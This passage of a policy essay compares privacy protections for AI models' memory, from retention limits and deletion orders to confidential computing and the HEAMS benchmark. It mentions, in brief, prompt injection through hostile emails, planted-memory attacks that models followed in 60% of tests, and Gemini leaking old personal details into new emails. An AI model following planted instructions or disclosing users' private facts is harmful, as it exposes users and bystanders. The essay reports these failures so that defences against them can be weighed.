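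Banning a use of personal data also stops deals that some people want, such as seeing ads instead of paying for an assistant. A ban is also hard to enforce when the use happens inside a company, where outsiders can't see it. And the company still has the data, which can leak or be stolen.

### Keeping data for less time

Deleting chats sooner leaves less data to leak, steal or misuse. Suppose someone has ten chats a day. A thief could find about 300 of them if the company deletes chats after 30 days, but about 18,250 if it keeps them for five years. Early deletion helps least with facts that people repeat. If the same person mentions her knee every week, the stored chats will always include a recent mention of it, even with a 30-day limit.

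A breach at Illuminate Education, which makes software for American schools, shows why regulators care about old data. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC settles with Illuminate for data breach of 10M students* (2025) recounts the government's complaint that a hacker used a former employee's login to get into the company's databases in late December 2021. The FTC says the breach affected 10.1 million students. Its order requires Illuminate to run a security programme, limit the data it collects and keeps, and delete what it doesn't need. A draft of the order required a written schedule of why the company collects data and when it will delete it, according to Mondaq's *FTC's proposed consent order with Illuminate Education*. The privacy group EPIC asked for stricter limits, and its *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports that the final version of June 2026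 includes many of its suggestions.

The case is stronger evidence of the problem than of whether the limits work, because they came more than four years after the breach. How much they would have helped if they had been in place before it depends on how many of the stolen records the schools no longer needed.

For an assistant, the main drawback of short retention is forgetting things the user still needs. An assistant that deletes everything after 30 days would forget a user's gluten allergy. The company could keep some facts longer, but it or its software would have to decide which. In workplaces, the employer can decide. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes an office assistant whose memory follows the same retention rules as email and documents, with a log that records each change. The log helps the employer investigate a poisoned memory, but the system gives the employee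 no additional control.

### Separating health, work and family

An assistant could keep separate memories for health, work and family, and search only the one a task needs. If the woman asks for an email to a colleague, the assistant would search only her work memory, so it can't add her diagnosis. This should reduce the kind of leak that Jarin and colleagues elicited from Gemini, where details from old material turned up in new emails.

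*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes one such design for phone assistants. The design ties each personal fact to one workspace, one user and one agent, but lets the same agent reuse general lessons for other users in that workspace. The same access checks apply when the assistant searches its memory, because a search could otherwise return an entry that the assistant isn't allowed to open directly. Removing personal details from shared lessons doesn't guarantee anonymity, according to the paper.

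Some information belongs to more than one category, though. The woman wants a desk near the lift because of her knee, which involves both health and work. The sister's email about her operation involves both family and health. The assistant then has to ask permission to combine the categories or decide for itself, and the separation was meant to avoid relying on its judgement.

An assistant's actions can also reveal information. Lin and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that knows about a medical restriction. The booking service is never told about the restriction, but it does receive the time the assistant chose because of it.

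### Ordering companies to delete data and models

A regulator can order a company that obtained data illegally to delete both the data and any model trained on it. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that the model keeps some of the data's value after the data is gone. If the company had to delete only the data, it could still profit from breaking the law.

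The FTC first used this remedy in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to a history by the law firm Mintz (2024). In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, which ran a photo app, 90 days to destroy any models the company had developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected data.

These orders tend to come late. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, without telling the users. About 12 years later, in April 2026, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It did so after the FTC reached a settlement with OkCupid that included no fine. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

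Deleting an assistant's model is also a blunt remedy. If a company trained a model on chats from 100 million people, including a million who had opted out, destroying it would harm everyone who uses it. Regulators may therefore hesitate to order deletion. On 30 March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said people saw such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). If companies stop expecting deletion orders, the possibility of one will deter them less.

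A deletion order that covers only the original records would miss the material derived from them. An assistant may have turned a chat into a summary, and the summary into a *skill*, a reusable set of instructions for a type of task. Lin and colleagues point out that deleting the source leaves both in place. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deletion has to remain meaningful even then. To make that possible, a company would have to record from the start what each item was derived from.

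### A duty of loyalty

The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog want the law to make companies loyal to the people whose data they hold, roughly as it makes a lawyer loyal to a client. A company could not use the data, or design its product, in ways that work against those people, even if they had clicked "agree". Solove wants to attach a similar duty of loyalty to murky consent.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog suggest that the law could presume certain practices disloyal unless the company proves otherwise. Suppose an assistant buys the woman a knee brace from a shop that pays the assistant's maker a commission, though another shop sells the same brace for less. Under the presumption, the maker would have to prove that the commission didn't influence the choice, whereas she would otherwise have to prove that it did.

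The usual objection to a duty of loyalty is that nobody knows what it requires. For example, it is unclear whether it would be disloyal to remind someone to exercise at the hour when she is most likely to obey. Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, answer that lawmakers should add specific rules in five areas: collection, personalisation, gatekeeping (controlling who else gets the data), influencing people, and mediating between them. But Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2024), in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, still conceded some uncertainty about what the duty should require. Specific rules would make it clearer, but the more of them lawmakers write, the less the general duty adds.

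Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen raised a different objection, based on company law. They argued that a duty of loyalty to users conflicts with the duties directors already owe to the company and its shareholders. If an intrusive feature is profitable, a director can't serve both users and shareholders. The conflict seems less serious if a statute creates the duty to users, because companies already have to obey laws that cost them money. It is more serious if the duty is vague, since directors could then resolve every doubt in favour of profit.

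In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue that directors of companies registered in Delaware, as many large American companies are, already have a duty to look after data. Personal data has become indispensable to these businesses, so directors must make sure that its use doesn't expose the company to foreseeable lawsuits or changes in the law. Privacy lawyers can use this argument now. But directors owe the duty to the company, not to its users, so it does little to prevent a practice that harms users but is profitable and likely to stay legal.

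The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* explains that supporters also hope a duty of loyalty would address harms to society that people can't account for in their individual choices. It's less clear that it would help a bystander. The sister never entrusted anything to the assistant's maker, so the company may owe her no loyalty.

### Security standards and liability

Security rules can require basic precautions, such as closing employees' accounts when they leave, which might have stopped the Illuminate hacker. They work less well against prompt injection, because nobody has found a complete fix for a rule to require. The Illuminate order imposed no financial penalty, and Mondaq described it as more of a compliance refresher than aggressive enforcement.

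Making companies pay for the harm a breach causes would give them a reason to go beyond the minimum. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, a breach would cost each of them $100, and the chance of a breach is 2% a year. If the company could halve that chance for $5 million a year, doing so would reduce the damages it could expect to pay by $10 million a year.

| | Company pays only its own losses | Company also compensates users |
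|---|---|---|
| Cost of a breach to the company | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Expected yearly saving from halving the risk | $0.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Is $5 million a year worth paying? | No | Yes |

The precaution prevents an expected $10 million of harm to users every year, but a company that bears only its own losses would skip it. Liability corrects this incentive only if people can collect damages. The woman would have to show that a thief got her diagnosis from the assistant and not from her clinic or her email provider, and put a price on the harm. A start-up might also go bankrupt before paying anyone, unless the law required it to carry insurance.

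### Processing data on the user's own device

If an assistant runs entirely on a phone, its maker never receives the data and so can't sell it, lose it or hand it to the police. A thief has to break into phones one by one instead of breaking into a single database.

Processing data on the phone limits what an assistant can do, because a phone can run only fairly small models. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) reports on a workshop that Stanford's AI institute, HAI, held with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business. It says most memory systems rely on models on outside servers to summarise and search what they store. It suggests letting small local models handle the sensitive steps and sending data to larger ones only with explicit permission.

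The label "on-device" can also overstate how much data stays on the device. Amazon's local option for Echo speakers kept the audio at home but sent transcripts to the company. Lin and colleagues note a similar problem when conversations stay on the device but summaries of them go into a shared library of skills.

### Servers that staff can't read

*Confidential computing* is meant to give data on a remote server some of the privacy it would have on a phone. Ordinary encryption protects a request only on its way to the server, where it must be decrypted so the model can process it. The server must therefore also prevent its own operators from reading the request. Apple has built such a system, Private Cloud Compute, for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone.

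The difficulty is that a server could lie about which software it is running. *Attestation* deals with this by making the server prove it. In outline, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes these steps:

1. Apple calculates a *measurement* of each version of its server software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It publishes the measurement in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
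2. When a server starts, a security chip checks the software and lets only approved code run. The chip also holds a private key that nobody can copy out of it.
3. When the user makes a request that the phone can't handle, the phone asks for available servers. Each one supplies a certificate for its key and a signed statement of its measurement.
4. The phone checks the certificate and looks for the measurement in the public log. If there is no match, it sends nothing.
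5. If there is a match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can open it. The machines that pass it along can't read it.
6. The server answers and deletes the request. Whenever it restarts, it also throws away the key to its storage, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

Apple left out the tools that engineers normally use to log in to a server and inspect it, so its staff cannot read a request even during an outage. An outside company relays requests and hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard for an attacker to direct a particular person's requests to a server the attacker controls.

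This is much stronger than a privacy policy because Apple can't quietly add software that copies people's requests. Phones would not connect to a server running that software unless it appeared in the log, where researchers could find it. They might not find it immediately, since Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging it. Attestation also proves only which software is running, not that it is free of flaws. The phone doing the checking runs Apple's software too, so the user still has to trust Apple to some extent.

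In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits judged Apple's design far better than many others, but noted that the promise to keep nothing can hold only while the servers are used only to answer requests. If Apple also used them to train models on users' data, the models would retain some of it. Lin and colleagues add that such systems depend on the hardware being sound. An observer may also learn something from which stored items a program opens, even without reading them.

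In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, including for tasks where an assistant uses tools. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple's phones will still trust only software Apple has approved, and that for the most sensitive parts the proof must come from at least two independent manufacturers. It says the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. Meta also plans a confidential version of Muse.

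None of these protections stops the woman's assistant from sending her diagnosis to the wrong person or following instructions in a hostile email. If the server keeps no data, the assistant's memory of her also has to be stored somewhere else, and that storage needs its own protection.

### Testing memory independently

Users can't inspect most of these protections, so someone else has to inspect them. In 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Canadian research institute Mila released two tools for inspecting the protections on AI assistants' memory.

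The Agent Memory System Card is a form on which developers describe what a system remembers, how information gets in and out, where the system stores it, what users can see, edit and delete, and what evidence supports the developer's claims (*Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, WebWire's copy of a Mila press release). Companies now scatter these facts across policies, technical documents and advertising. Mozilla says people should be able to "compare memory systems the same way you compare cars", in a post that Downes quotes in *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* (2026). But developers can leave the card blank or describe their systems too favorably.

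The other tool, HEAMS, tests how memory systems behave. It uses five criteria:

- *performance*, or whether memory helps the agent do its tasks
- *efficiency*, or what the memory costs in time, money and storage
- *privacy*, or whether stored facts come out only where they belong
- *user sovereignty*, or whether people can see, correct, delete and limit what the system keeps
- *security*, or whether it resists content that an attacker has planted

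Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested it on five memory systems and on an agent without memory. For the privacy test, the agent had to write 729 messages using a store of invented personal details, some of which the recipient shouldn't see. In a separate test, users asked the agent to forget 100 facts. The table gives percentages.

| System | Correct answers about long histories | Helpful messages | Messages with a leak | Helpful and leak-free | Facts forgotten on request |
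|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7 | 34 | 3 | 33 | – |
| Recent history pasted into the prompt | 51 | 95 | 69 | 29 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 71 | 77 | 69 | 23 | 0 |
| Letta | 55 | 76 | 62 | 23 | 19 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71 | 95 | 72 | 27 | 0 |
| MilaMem | 73 | 75 | 58 | 31 | 47 |
| MilaMem with a disclosure rule | – | 70 | 32 | 46 | – |

Memory made the agents far more useful but also far more likely to leak sensitive information. On the strictest measure, which counted only messages that were both helpful and leak-free, the agent with no memory beat all five systems. Only MilaMem, the researchers' prototype, did better, and only after they added a rule under which a second language model checks each memory and withholds sensitive ones unless the task clearly needs them. The rule cut the share of messages with a leak by almost half but made the agent slightly less helpful.

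The researchers also tested a rule that let users ban a category such as health. A filter at the point of storage reduced the number of banned facts MilaMem could later recall from all 96 to at most 15, but it also discarded about one permitted fact in six. Without protection, MilaMem's answers followed a planted memory in 60% of 360 attacks. Filters on both storage and recall reduced this to 11%. These are the best direct tests of retention rules for an assistant's memory so far, and they suggest that such rules work fairly well but not reliably.

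MilaMem did best on forgetting, but it only hides a memory from searches and keeps it in a raw log, where a thief or a court could still get it. Some of the zero scores are partly unfair. Mem0 can delete a record by its number, but the researchers' connection to it didn't offer this, and HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only if it receives the exact text. No system scored above 4% on corrections, which counted only if they also carried through to every dependent fact.

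Goel and colleagues tested components that developers build into agents, not finished products such as ChatGPT or Muse. They ran each system once, in one configuration. A language model graded most of the answers, and nobody checked its grades against human ones. The tests involve only chat, so they miss leaks that happen when an agent fills in forms or browses the web. HEAMS is still useful for comparing designs, but it can protect people only if companies act on the results or regulators require them to.

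### Letting users hold the memory

If users hold their assistant's memory themselves, they can take it with them when they leave a company, so the company can't use it to keep them as customers. Tech Policy Press' *Forget me, forget me not* compares an agent that has read someone's correspondence for years to an executive assistant whom that person would pay a lot to bring to a new job.

Google's import tool copies data from one company to another. The Stanford workshop's more ambitious proposal is a single store that the user controls and different assistants query. An assistant would request the data it needs, and software in front of the store would check its permission, select the relevant entries and log the access. In the workshop report's example, a family moves to another state and lets the new clinic see their son's vaccinations but not the rest of his health record.

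People have tried to build such stores before. The report says earlier versions, known as pods, struggled because running one's own server was difficult and few apps worked with them. Language models may make this easier, because people can state their wishes in ordinary words. But companies still have to agree on a format, and those whose assistants hold the richest memories have the least reason to. PAMSPEC, a draft design for agents' memory, states that it is not an official internet standard. New America warns that even a shared standard for connecting agents, such as the Model Context Protocol, concentrates control over how agents connect.

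User-held memory could also make some risks worse. Assistants can keep the entries they receive, so copies can build up as a user switches between them. The store holds her health, work and family details in one place, which makes it worth stealing, and she may guard it less well than a large company would. She also has to decide who may see what, so this protection requires some of the choices that the other protections remove.

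The table shows how each protection applies to five risks. Bystanders benefit least because most of these protections control what happens to their data only after an assistant has collected it.

| Protection | Excess storage | Misuse by the provider | Leakage | Theft | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | No effect | Reduces it, if someone enforces the ban | Little effect | No effect | Reduces it, if the ban covers their data |
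| Short retention | Reduces it | Leaves less to misuse | Leaves less to leak | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less about them |
| Separate memories | No effect | Little effect | Reduces it within each task | Helps if the thief reaches only one | Helps a little |
| Deletion orders | Reduce it, often years later | Deter it | Little effect | Leave less to steal | Help if the order covers their data |
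| Duty of loyalty | May reduce it | Reduces it, once its meaning is clear | May reduce it | Little effect | Unclear |
| Security standards and liability | Make old data costlier to keep | Little effect | May reduce it | Reduce it | Help, since thieves take their data too |
| Processing on the device | Moves it to the user | Largely prevents it | No effect on what the assistant sends | Replaces one large target with many small ones | Keeps their data from the provider |
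| Confidential computing | Reduces it, if the server keeps nothing | Largely prevents it | No effect on what the assistant sends | Reduces it on the server | Keeps their data from the provider's staff |
| Independent testing | Can reveal it | Reveals little of it | Can reveal it | Can reveal weaknesses | Little effect so far |
| User-held memory | May add copies | Reduces it, unless providers keep copies | Reduces it, if permissions are narrow | Adds a target | Little effect |
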